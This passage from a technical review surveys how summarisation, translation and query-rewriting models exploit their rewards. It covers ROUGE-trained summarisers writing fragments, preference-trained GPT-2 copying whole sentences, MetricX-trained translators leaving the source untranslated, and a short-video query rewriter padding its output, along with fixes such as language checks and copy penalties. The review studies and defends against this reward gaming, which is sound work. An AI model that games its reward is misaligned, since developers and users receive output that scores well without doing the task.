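Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a neural summariser directly on ROUGE-L. They first trained it to predict the words of the reference summaries. Then, for each article, the model generated one summary by random sampling and another by taking the most likely word at every step. Training made the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two, and less likely if it was the lower. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10.

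| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest score and the least readable summaries, which usually had several short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a Formula One report included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the one from the model trained only on references. Fragments like these can earn credit because ROUGE doesn't measure grammar. The same summary opened with two sentences taken almost word for word from the article, but Paulus and colleagues didn't measure how common such copying was.

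In a follow-up paper, *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network with and without the ROUGE-L reward and counted the novel n-grams. They also tried adding a reward for novelty.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Novel two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 39.21 | 15.47 | 14.1% |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 41.02 | 16.62 | 12.9% |
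| With ROUGE-L and novelty rewards | 40.61 | 15.84 | 22.8% |

The ROUGE-L reward made the summaries slightly more extractive. The effect was larger in a version of the network with a separate language model for choosing new words, where the share of novel two-word runs fell from 15.3% to 10.9%. But the network had a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article, and it already copied heavily before it received any ROUGE reward. When it had been trained only to predict the human references, 14.1% of its two-word runs were novel, compared with about 52% in the references themselves.

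### Why new wording costs ROUGE points

Kryściński and colleagues compared the five best versions of each type of model and found that, within every type, higher ROUGE scores went with less novelty. Although the references contain many new phrases, about 86% of their distinct words also occur in the article, so copied passages can match those words. New phrases may fail to match because the references include only some of the acceptable wordings.

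New phrases in a summary seldom match the reference summary, even when a modern language model writes them. *BLooP* (2026) examined a Llama model's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and found that only 3.2% of the model's new two-word sequences (those not in the article) also appeared in the reference.

Reducing copying can therefore lower the score. In *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) took an already trained summariser and penalised candidate summaries that relied too much on copying. The share of 25-word runs in its summaries that came straight from the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2. Some of the drop in ROUGE-1 may be due to length, because the new summaries averaged 50 tokens instead of 60 and, as Weber and colleagues point out, recall favours longer summaries.

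The trade-off doesn't always hold. *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) compared a standard copying network with two variants, one trained to copy every word in the reference summary that also occurred in the article, and the other trained to copy only words outside the model's vocabulary.

| Network | ROUGE-1 | Novel two-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.66 | 5.4% |
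| Copies every available word | 38.76 | 3.5% |
| Copies only unknown words | 39.31 | 6.6% |

The last network improved on the standard one in both columns, although it still wrote far fewer new phrases than the references, where 56.2% were new. A larger vocabulary brought the trade-off back, raising novelty to 10.5% but lowering ROUGE-1 to 38.11.

Choi and colleagues also had three people compare the summaries of 50 articles. The evaluators judged the variant that copied more to be more factual than the other in 28.7% of comparisons and less factual in 2.0%. They judged it less abstractive in 31.3% and more abstractive in 4.0%. Most comparisons were ties, but the pattern suggests copying had a benefit that ROUGE doesn't measure directly.

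### GPT-2 trained on human choices

Researchers at OpenAI replaced ROUGE with human judgement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a general language model with no special mechanism for copying. They trained it separately on CNN/Daily Mail and on TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

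Paid labellers read a text with four summaries and picked the best. A reward model, built from the same GPT-2, then learned to predict their choices. It gives each summary $y_i$ of a text $x$ a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the predicted probability that a labeller picks summary $y_b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If one summary scores 1 and the other three score 0, for example, the model predicts that a labeller will pick the higher-scoring one 48% of the time.

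The researchers then trained the summariser on two million texts, some of them repeatedly, using the reward model's score minus a KL penalty as the reward. As the summariser's writing changed, labellers judged its latest summaries and the researchers retrained the reward model, 19 times after the first round. The main models each used 60,000 labels. This training did not use the human-written references, so it did not reward the model for matching their wording.

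Ziegler and colleagues set the KL penalty weight β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and scaled the reward so that scores for the starting model's summaries had a standard deviation of 1. If one summary's reward were one standard deviation higher than another's, the best policy under this penalty would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000, even at the larger β. Training can stop well short of that optimum, as the researchers found on a simpler task, but with a penalty this weak, copying could still become much more common if the reward model favours it.

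Copying spread, and the trained models lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. When the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the human references and then applied the same kind of training, the figures were only 6% and 30%. They also checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the text didn't support.

| Model | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/Daily Mail |
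|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on references | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on references, then human choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on human choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The paper's text gives the last model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, but the counts come to 87% and 97%. The difference is at most one summary and doesn't affect the comparison. When models paraphrased, they often changed the meaning by swapping names or merging sentences.

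Labellers strongly preferred the copying models to almost everything else. For each comparison, three labellers judged summaries of 1,024 texts and the majority decided. The table shows how often the model trained only on human choices won.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| Trained on references | 97% | 80% |
| Trained on references, then human choices | 80% | 74% |
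| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

After training on 60,000 labels, the model produced summaries that were slightly less popular than the first three sentences of the text, a baseline known as lead-3. Lead-3 beat the human-written reference summaries 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail.

The model was selective about which openings it copied. It began its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hello" or "okay". For news, the figures were 77.6% overall and 1.4% for articles that opened with a short label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" for this reason. They cautioned that the reward model may not explain the selectivity, because GPT-2 also avoided such openings before this training.

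### Accuracy or a labelling shortcut

The first of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. Under the labelling instructions, a summary was bad if it included information that wasn't in the text, and news summaries also couldn't include quotations that didn't appear word for word in the article. The instructions didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and those summaries were accurate, so labellers picked them and training reinforced the copying.

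The accuracy counts fit this explanation, since a labeller who cared only about accuracy would usually have preferred the copying model to the alternatives, most of which made frequent mistakes. But the researchers acknowledge that the explanation doesn't show why labellers so strongly preferred lead-3 and the trained model to summaries written by people.

Their other explanation is that some labellers used copying as a shortcut. It takes much less time to see that a sentence appears in the article than to judge whether a paraphrase is correct, and the labelling system made it hard to catch careless work quickly. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, and random choices would agree 25% of the time.

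Comparing copied sentences with accurate paraphrases of the same content would help separate the two explanations. If labellers cared only about accuracy, the copies and paraphrases should do about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues didn't run this test.

Whichever explanation is right, a reward learned from people's choices can favour copying even when training involves no overlap metric. On CNN/Daily Mail, the copying model had a lower ROUGE-1 score (37.4) than the model that started from the references and copied much less (40.1). Like ROUGE, people's judgements are a proxy for summary quality, and the labels may reflect what labellers could check quickly.

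Another possible reply is that the labellers were right. Three accurate sentences from the article may serve a reader who wants the facts better than a fluent paraphrase that confuses two people's names. A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers reported evidence for this view.

### Closer supervision of the labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what the labellers rewarded. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary. This made it harder to reward a sentence just because it looked familiar. The instructions listed several qualities, and the first was whether the summary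 captured the essence of the post.

The team also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which left more time to check them. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Chance agreement between two summaries would be 50%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which were for choices among four.

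The models were larger, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and all learned from the Reddit references before training on human choices. Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, after adjustment for length.

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by finding the longest series of two-word runs that occurred in the same order in the summary and the source text, then dividing its length by the number of two-word runs in the summary.

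| Model | TL;DR, before and after human feedback | CNN/Daily Mail, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 49.0% → 53.3% | 59.5% → 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 48.9% → 46.0% | 56.9% → 51.2% |

Training on human choices made the smaller model copy slightly more and the larger one slightly less, so this training doesn't have to produce a model that lifts whole sentences. But better labels may not fully explain the result, since the team changed several things at once. In the 2019 experiments, starting from a model trained on references had already cut copying sharply, even with the less reliable labels.

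The new labels also help explain why the labellers had earlier liked lead-3. On CNN/Daily Mail, the better-trained labellers still rated it above the references, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 compared with 5.54. Lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer, but they still scored an estimated 5.68 after adjusting for length.

Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which lead-3 had beaten the reference by at least three points. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because it was written for someone who had already seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable. Preferring extraction to the references was therefore often sensible for this dataset, and they wondered whether it needed abstractive summarisation at all.

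On Reddit posts from TL;DR, by contrast, simple extractive baselines did poorly with the new labellers, although lead-3 had beaten the references 97% of the time with the old ones. In one post about a mistake at work, the first two sentences gave the ages of the writer and her boss and said that she had two jobs, but didn't mention the mistake. A labeller gave this extract 7 out of 7 for accuracy and 3 for overall quality. The difference between the old and new labellers' judgements makes the shortcut explanation more convincing for TL;DR than for news. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the Reddit data and rewritten the instructions.

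The researchers also preferred summaries that copied more, so the preference was not limited to careless labellers. Given two summaries from the smaller model trained on Reddit references, the researchers chose the one with more copying 62% of the time, and labellers did so 58% of the time. With summaries from the larger model trained on human choices, the labellers' figure fell to 53%, close to chance. Copying may be a useful sign of quality when a model often paraphrases badly, but become less useful as the model improves.

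### Selecting by ROUGE or by a learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE and their reward models as targets for best-of-n selection. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on references, and asked labellers to compare the one each target scored highest with the human reference. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selection by any of the reward models. But training a summariser too hard against an early reward model eventually made its summaries worse.

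ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the models trained on references, but on about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The larger reward model still matched their preferences on 62% of those pairs.

This experiment shows that ROUGE was a poor target, but not that selecting summaries by ROUGE favoured copying. Stiennon and colleagues don't report how much the selected summaries copied, and their other figures suggest that the effect may have been small. In pairs of Reddit summaries from the model used for selection, the summary with the higher ROUGE score copied more in only 52% of cases. For news summaries from a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the figure was 46%.

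These results differ from those of Kryściński and colleagues, who found that ROUGE fell as novelty rose across different versions of a network. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from a single model, which could help explain the discrepancy, as could differences between the networks and datasets. The link between ROUGE and copying therefore seems weaker and more variable in summarisation than in tasks where the reference is nearly identical to the input.

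### Rewards for faithfulness

A faithful summary contains only what the input supports. Faithfulness metrics try to check this, for example by testing whether the article entails each claim. A copied sentence passes easily, while a paraphrase may introduce a mistake, or the metric may wrongly flag it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) says that such metrics favour extractive summaries and cites studies from 2022 and 2023 which found that improvements in faithfulness often came from copying. It also cites a 2023 study by Roit and colleagues, in which rewarding entailment could make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

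*BLooP* shows the trade-off between faithfulness and new wording in a recent language model, although it involves no reward or training. It changes how the model chooses words so that it follows the article's wording more closely. Human evaluators found the summaries more faithful and no less readable, but the summaries used less new wording. The Llama model's summaries contained 3.5% of the novel two-word sequences in the references without the change and 1.5% with it. The new phrases that remained were slightly more likely to match the reference, at 3.6% compared with 3.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model copied selectively, and they consider the trade-off worthwhile.

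*Copying Is Not Grounding* is more critical of copying. It studies systems that retrieve documents and write long answers from them, and reports that models learn to exploit faithfulness rewards by copying and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. This is more direct evidence than *BLooP* provides about the effect of a reward, but it concerns long answers, not summaries. Someone asking a question may need material from several documents combined and explained, whereas the opening of a news article can already be a good summary of it.

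Some developers deliberately encourage copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a 2026 method by Long and colleagues that trains retrieval systems to copy more so that they invent less. It also cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues of AI search engines, which found that answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and that people found those answers less useful.

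## Rewards computed without a reference text

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on human choices, and the summarisers copied whole sentences even though their reward involved no reference summary. Models have also learned to return their input when the reward was an automatic score for meaning or a measure of how well a search engine performed.

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

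A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an output. COMET, a common one for translation, takes the source sentence, the output and a reference. Because it compares meanings instead of counting shared words, it can give credit for "start" where the reference has "begin".

Quality estimation scores a translation without a reference. It is useful partly because references are expensive and, for many languages, very scarce. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) adds a conceptual reason: accuracy is by definition a relation between a translation and its source.

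Many of these metrics are built on a multilingual encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) so that sentences with the same meaning end up close together, whatever their language. The simplest score one could compute from such an encoder $e$ is the cosine similarity

$$\text{sim}(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(\hat{y})}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(\hat{y}) \rVert}$$

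where $x$ is the source and $\hat{y}$ the translation. Its maximum is 1. A good German translation of an English sentence might score 0.9. The English sentence itself scores exactly 1, since its vector is identical to the source's, and nothing in the formula requires the output to be in German.

Real metrics learn from human ratings, so in principle they could learn to give an untranslated sentence a low score. But translation systems probably return the source unchanged too rarely to supply many examples to learn from.

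### Scoring a copied source

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested how metrics score a copy of the source text submitted as the answer. For translation, they took 1,000 German sentences with two human translations into English. They used one translation as the reference and scored the other as the answer, then replaced that answer with the German source. They repeated the test on 100 Chinese paragraphs from TED talks. For summarisation, they used 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The published highlights were the answer, ten other human summaries were the references, and the copy was the entire article. A metric failed if the copies did not score lower on average than the human answers.

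Higher is better for every metric in the table.

| Metric | Task | Human answer | Copied source | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | German–English | 0.531 | −0.079 | Human |
| COMET-QE (no reference) | German–English | 0.114 | 0.126 | Copy |
| COMET-QE | TED talks | 0.062 | 0.073 | Copy |
| COMET | Summaries | −0.575 | −0.584 | Human |
| COMET-QE | Summaries | 0.059 | 0.048 | Human |
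| BERTScore, precision | Summaries | 0.181 | −0.177 | Human |
| BERTScore, recall | Summaries | 0.266 | 0.332 | Copy |
| BERTScore, F-score | Summaries | 0.223 | 0.065 | Human |
| BARTScore, precision | Summaries | −2.718 | −3.022 | Human |
| BARTScore, recall | Summaries | −3.249 | −2.834 | Copy |
| BARTScore, F-score | Summaries | −2.984 | −2.928 | Copy |
| BARTScore, faithfulness | Summaries | −1.376 | −0.368 | Copy |
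| UniEval, overall | Summaries | 0.864 | 0.920 | Copy |

COMET, which uses a reference translation, scored the copied German source far below the human translation. COMET-QE, which uses no reference, scored the copy higher, though by only 0.012. He and colleagues explain that COMET-QE relies on a multilingual encoder and does not check the output language. Even a tie would be a problem in training, because copying is much easier than translating.

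BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests, but they don't conclude that it is the better metric, because learned metrics match human judgments more closely on ordinary translations.

The summarisation failures have other causes. BERTScore uses vectors to match the words of two texts. A copy of the entire article has high recall because it contains most of the reference, but its precision is low, so its F-score is well below the human summary's.

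BARTScore's faithfulness variant is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the summary, given the article. The scores in the table correspond to a typical probability of about 69% per token for the copied article and 25% for the human summary. The copy scores higher because the model can easily predict text that is already in its input. Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them reverses the order, with −166 for the copy and −83 for the human summary, but a summary could then score well just by being very short.

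UniEval scores a text by asking a language model about its coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A copied news article does well on all four, and none of them measures brevity.

He and colleagues suggest that evaluators reject outputs that nearly match the source, check the length of summaries and use a program to identify the language of translations. If the metric is also the reward, these checks have to be part of training.

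### Translation models trained on quality estimation

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation into languages with few translated texts. They had 254,000 sentences in 22 source languages but no translations, so they trained with GRPO on a quality-estimation reward. They chose MetricX, a leading metric that works with or without a reference and scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best.

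With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43% for LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.01. In some language directions, models copied the source sentence, and MetricX gave these copies a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues don't report how often outputs repeated the source or list the translation directions where this happened. The 92.43% figure includes all outputs in the wrong language, among them translations into a third language, such as Portuguese instead of Spanish, and untranslated paraphrases of the source.

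They print MetricX scores for some of these outputs. Here are three of the source sentences:

| Direction and subject | Translation with added content | Translation into a third language | Paraphrase in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, a doorbell company | −3.70 | −3.59 | −0.66 |
| English–Chinese, gymnastics | −2.05 | −2.36 | −3.08 |
| French–German, workplace rules | −0.29 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

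For the doorbell sentence, an English paraphrase scored three points higher than a Chinese translation. For the other two sentences, the paraphrase scored lowest, though the French paraphrase was only 0.08 below the German translation. These examples show that MetricX barely penalised the failure to translate at all. They don't show that a paraphrase would outscore a correct translation, because the translations in the first column all contain material that the source doesn't.

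A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, exposed another weakness by writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation, and Liu and colleagues think the metric treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The larger models didn't repeat their translations.

### Repairing the reward

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX and added two more components, calling the resulting method WALAR. The first is word alignment, which checks whether each word in the source has a counterpart in the translation. A multilingual encoder gives every word a vector that depends on its context. The program pairs a source word with a translated word if their similarity exceeds a threshold in both directions. If it finds $W$ pairs between a source of $m$ words and a translation of $n$ words, the precision is $W/n$, the recall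 is $W/m$, and the F-score is

$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2W}{m+n}$$

Additional content raises $n$ without adding pairs, and omitted content leaves source words unpaired, so both lower the score.

But alignment also favours copying. A copied word keeps its meaning, so it pairs easily with the original, and a fully copied sentence can get an alignment score of 1. Liu and colleagues found that this could produce code-switching, where the model leaves some source words untranslated. GlotLID, a language identification program, often missed these mixtures because most of the sentence was in the target language.

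They therefore added a second program, MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and removes them. GlotLID then identifies the language of what is left. If $y'$ is the translation after this removal, the full reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{align}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output in the wrong language earns −25, the same as the worst possible translation in the right language, so it can never earn more than an output in the right language. Without the language check, a copy of the source would earn 0 + 20 = 20, the highest reward available.

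An invented example shows the effect of removing copied words. Suppose a source has ten words and a full translation also has ten, eight of which pair up with source words. Its alignment score is 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. Another output has three words copied from the source and seven translated words. All three copied words pair up, as do six of the translated ones. With the copied words included, the score is 0.9 and adds 18 points, so copying raises the reward. With them removed, six pairs remain between ten source words and seven translated ones, and the score drops to 12/17, or about 0.71, which adds only about 14 points.

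Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with each version of the reward. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and xCOMET is a learned metric, computed here with references. The researchers gave outputs in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score. Both metrics are reported for translation from a set of representative languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
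|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check almost eliminated outputs in the wrong language, but the model now added material to its translations, which averaged 79 tokens when the references averaged 62. Training with this reward lowered spBLEU but raised xCOMET by five points. Adding word alignment to the reward brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its value before training. The paper describes the full reward as best on both metrics, although xCOMET was about half a point higher without alignment.

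Choosing the weight of 20 involved a similar conflict. As Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0 to 20, spBLEU on development data rose from 12.88 to 19.71, while xCOMET fell from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, both were lower than at 20. They used spBLEU to choose the weight, partly because training on one learned metric can inflate scores on others. The reward uses no references, but the researchers needed some to choose the weight.

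Across 1,414 language directions, the full reward raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. Using the same reward for selection, by sampling 32 translations of each sentence and fine-tuning the model on the one with the highest reward, raised it to 18.82.

Native speakers compared the trained model with the original LLaMAX in two translation directions. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, rated the two equal in 34%, and so preferred the original in about 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and about 10%. This is good evidence that training with the full reward improved translation, at least in those two directions. It doesn't show how much each component contributed, because the speakers didn't judge the models trained on the partial rewards.

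In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model on learned metrics alone, and its BLEU score fell rapidly while the reward rose. They attributed this to vague paraphrases or copied source words, but didn't measure how common either was. When they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose. Adding BLEU can discourage copying in translation, but it would reward copying in simplification or error correction.

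### Search queries returned unchanged

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, found copying with a reward that doesn't compare texts. They trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search engine finds better documents. For example, the query "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" becomes easier to answer if the rewrite names Elon Musk.

The reward was NDCG@10, a standard measure of whether the relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. If $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 when the document in position $i$ is relevant and 0 when it isn't, then

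$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $Z$ is the highest value the sum could have. With one relevant document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. When the user's own query already puts that document first, no rewrite can do better, and a slightly unlucky choice of words can lose more than a third of the score.

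When Wang and colleagues reproduced earlier methods, the models drifted towards returning the query unchanged. One reason was that modern search systems already do well with the original queries. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.6633. Rewrites by Qwen3-4B scored 0.6366 before Wang and colleagues trained it, and those by two larger Qwen models scored even lower, so these rewrites made the search worse on average. Better rewrites were possible, since GPT-4.1's scored 0.7118.

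Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark made the copying worse. Many search systems were trained on its datasets, so they may be unusually sensitive to the exact wording of the questions, and even a sensible rewrite can sharply reduce retrieval performance. Some earlier prompts also included an instruction to keep the query if the model couldn't find a better one.

One remedy tried was to reword the prompt to encourage the model to explore different rewrites. The other was to subtract a fixed penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. The modification rate is the share of queries that the trained model changed.

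| Training on HotpotQA | Modification rate | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the query to stay unchanged | 0.509 | 0.671 |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.951 | 0.694 |
| The same prompt with a penalty for copying | 0.998 | 0.692 |

With the first prompt, the model returned almost half the queries unchanged, partly because the prompt allowed this. But it also failed to make some rewrites that would have improved retrieval, since changing only the prompt raised both the modification rate and the retrieval score.

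The rewrites themselves also seem to have improved. An unchanged query scores the same as the original, so the whole gain over 0.6633 must come from the queries the model changed. If all these scores come from the same test queries, the gain per changed query was about 0.015 with the first prompt and 0.032 with the second.

The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies, but the retrieval score fell by 0.002. Wang and colleagues explain that some original queries are already the best available, so forcing a change makes the search slightly worse. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the explanation is plausible. Suppose the original query scores 0.95 and the best rewrite 0.94. With the 0.02 penalty in their table (their text gives 0.05), the copy's reward falls to 0.93, below the rewrite's 0.94, so the model learns to prefer the worse query. A model that had every score in advance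 would lose less than 0.02 on any query this way. But a real model has to learn a general habit of changing queries, which can lower the score by more on those it should have left alone.

The way GRPO scales rewards helps explain how such a small penalty could nearly eliminate copying. Suppose the model samples 16 outputs for a query, of which 15 are rewrites that find the documents exactly as well as the original and one is a copy. Only the copy is penalised, and GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so the copy's $A_k$ is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 0.02 or 0.5. A group of only copies still gives no signal, so the penalty works only if the model samples some rewrites, which a prompt that encourages rewriting makes more likely.

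A conditional penalty can avoid punishing copies that are already good. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one for post-editing, where a model revises its own draft translation. An unchanged draft earns zero if its estimated quality is below 0.95 and keeps its normal reward otherwise. If the quality estimate is right, the model can leave a good draft alone without losing its reward.

### A query rewriter that learned to pad

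Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a query rewriter for a major short-video platform whose model gamed its reward by writing too much. It rewrites a search using the last video the person watched. The reward depends on how relevant the platform's own ranking model considers the rewrite to three groups of videos: those that people tended to click, those they tended to ignore, and a few chosen at random. If $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$ are the average relevance scores for these groups, the reward before any penalties is

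$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

with upper and lower limits on its value. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week while the reward kept improving. The model had learned to add phrases covering several things the person might have meant. The ranking model slightly favours shared words, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones, so the extra phrases raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ more than $S_{\text{neg}}$. Rewrites also had a limit of 30 tokens. The ranking model scored only the part within the limit, so running past it cost nothing.

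Wen and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a factor that falls slightly once a rewrite exceeds 25 tokens, and by a further 0.98 if the rewrite hits the limit. Together, the two factors reduce the reward by at most about 3%. The researchers trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalty, and tested both versions on the following week's data.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
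|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Rewrites cut off at the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The reward includes the penalty, so avoiding the penalty may explain the entire gain in reward. It can't explain the gain in relevance, so the shorter rewrites seem to have been at least as useful. But more than a third still reached the limit.

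The reward favoured copying less here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In one comparison, the original queries received an average reward of 1.01 and the untrained model's rewrites received 1.60. The rewriter had information about the video the person had just watched, so it could add details that the query lacked. But on a larger test set, the untrained model's rewrites beat the original query only 47.6% of the time, so leaving the query unchanged was still often better. When the original query scored clearly higher than all 30 sampled rewrites, Wen and colleagues used it as the preferred answer in training.

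Translation models trained on a reward without references don't always copy either. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's subtitle translations from a weaker model's, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. The weaker model, when trained on this reward, began adding content that wasn't in the source. The reward model had learned from the weaker model's original translations, so it became unreliable as that model's translations changed. The paper's main method therefore retrains the reward model repeatedly on new outputs.

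### When copying is the safe choice

A model can learn to copy its input when the input already scores well and changing it is risky. Suppose an unchanged query always gets a reward of 0.66, while a rewrite gets 0.86 on half the queries and 0.40 on the other half. Rewriting every query gets 0.63 on average, so a model that can't tell which queries will benefit does better by always copying. A model that rewrites only the queries that benefit would average 0.76, but copying is much easier to learn because it is the same action for every input.

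The HotpotQA results fit this account well, because the original queries scored higher than the untrained model's rewrites, and GPT-4.1's rewrites scored higher than both. Translation with MetricX probably fits too. A repeated source gets a perfect score, while an attempt in a language the model barely knows may contain serious errors. If this explains the copying, models should repeat the source most often in the directions they translate worst. Liu and colleagues could check this by counting copies in each direction.

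## Metrics and penalties that discourage copying

BLEU can't detect copying because its formula doesn't include the input. The simplest fix is to compute BLEU against the input as well and subtract that from the original score.

### Subtracting overlap with the input

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed this for paraphrasing and called it iBLEU. For an output $o$, an input $x$ and references $R$,

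$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha \cdot \text{BLEU}(o, R) - (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{BLEU}(o, x)$$

A smaller $\alpha$ penalises overlap with the input more heavily. An unchanged copy has a BLEU of 100 against the input, so it loses $100(1-\alpha)$ points.

In the committee example, the unchanged sentence had a BLEU of 73.5 and the rewrite 43.0. The rewrite also scores 43.0 against the input, because it shares the same runs of words with the input and the reference. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the unchanged sentence gets 0.8 × 73.5 − 0.2 × 100 = 38.8, and the rewrite gets 0.8 × 43.0 − 0.2 × 43.0 = 25.8. The rewrite scores higher only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.65.

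A one-word change scores higher than either. Replacing "commence" with "start" or with "cancel" scores 44.1. Both versions have the same BLEU against the reference as the copy but overlap less with the input, so they score higher than the copy at any $\alpha$ below 1. iBLEU therefore breaks the tie in favour of changing a word, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Sun and Zhou paraphrased English sentences by translating them into Chinese and back. They tuned the two translation systems together to maximise iBLEU, and two annotators judged the outputs for 100 sentences at each setting.

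| Tuning | BLEU against references | BLEU against input | Almost the same as the input | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system separately | 27.16 | 35.42 | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Together, α = 1 | 30.75 | 53.51 | 31% | 8% |
| Together, α = 0.9 | 28.28 | 48.08 | 11.5% | 10% |
| Together, α = 0.8 | 27.39 | 35.64 | 10% | 9.5% |
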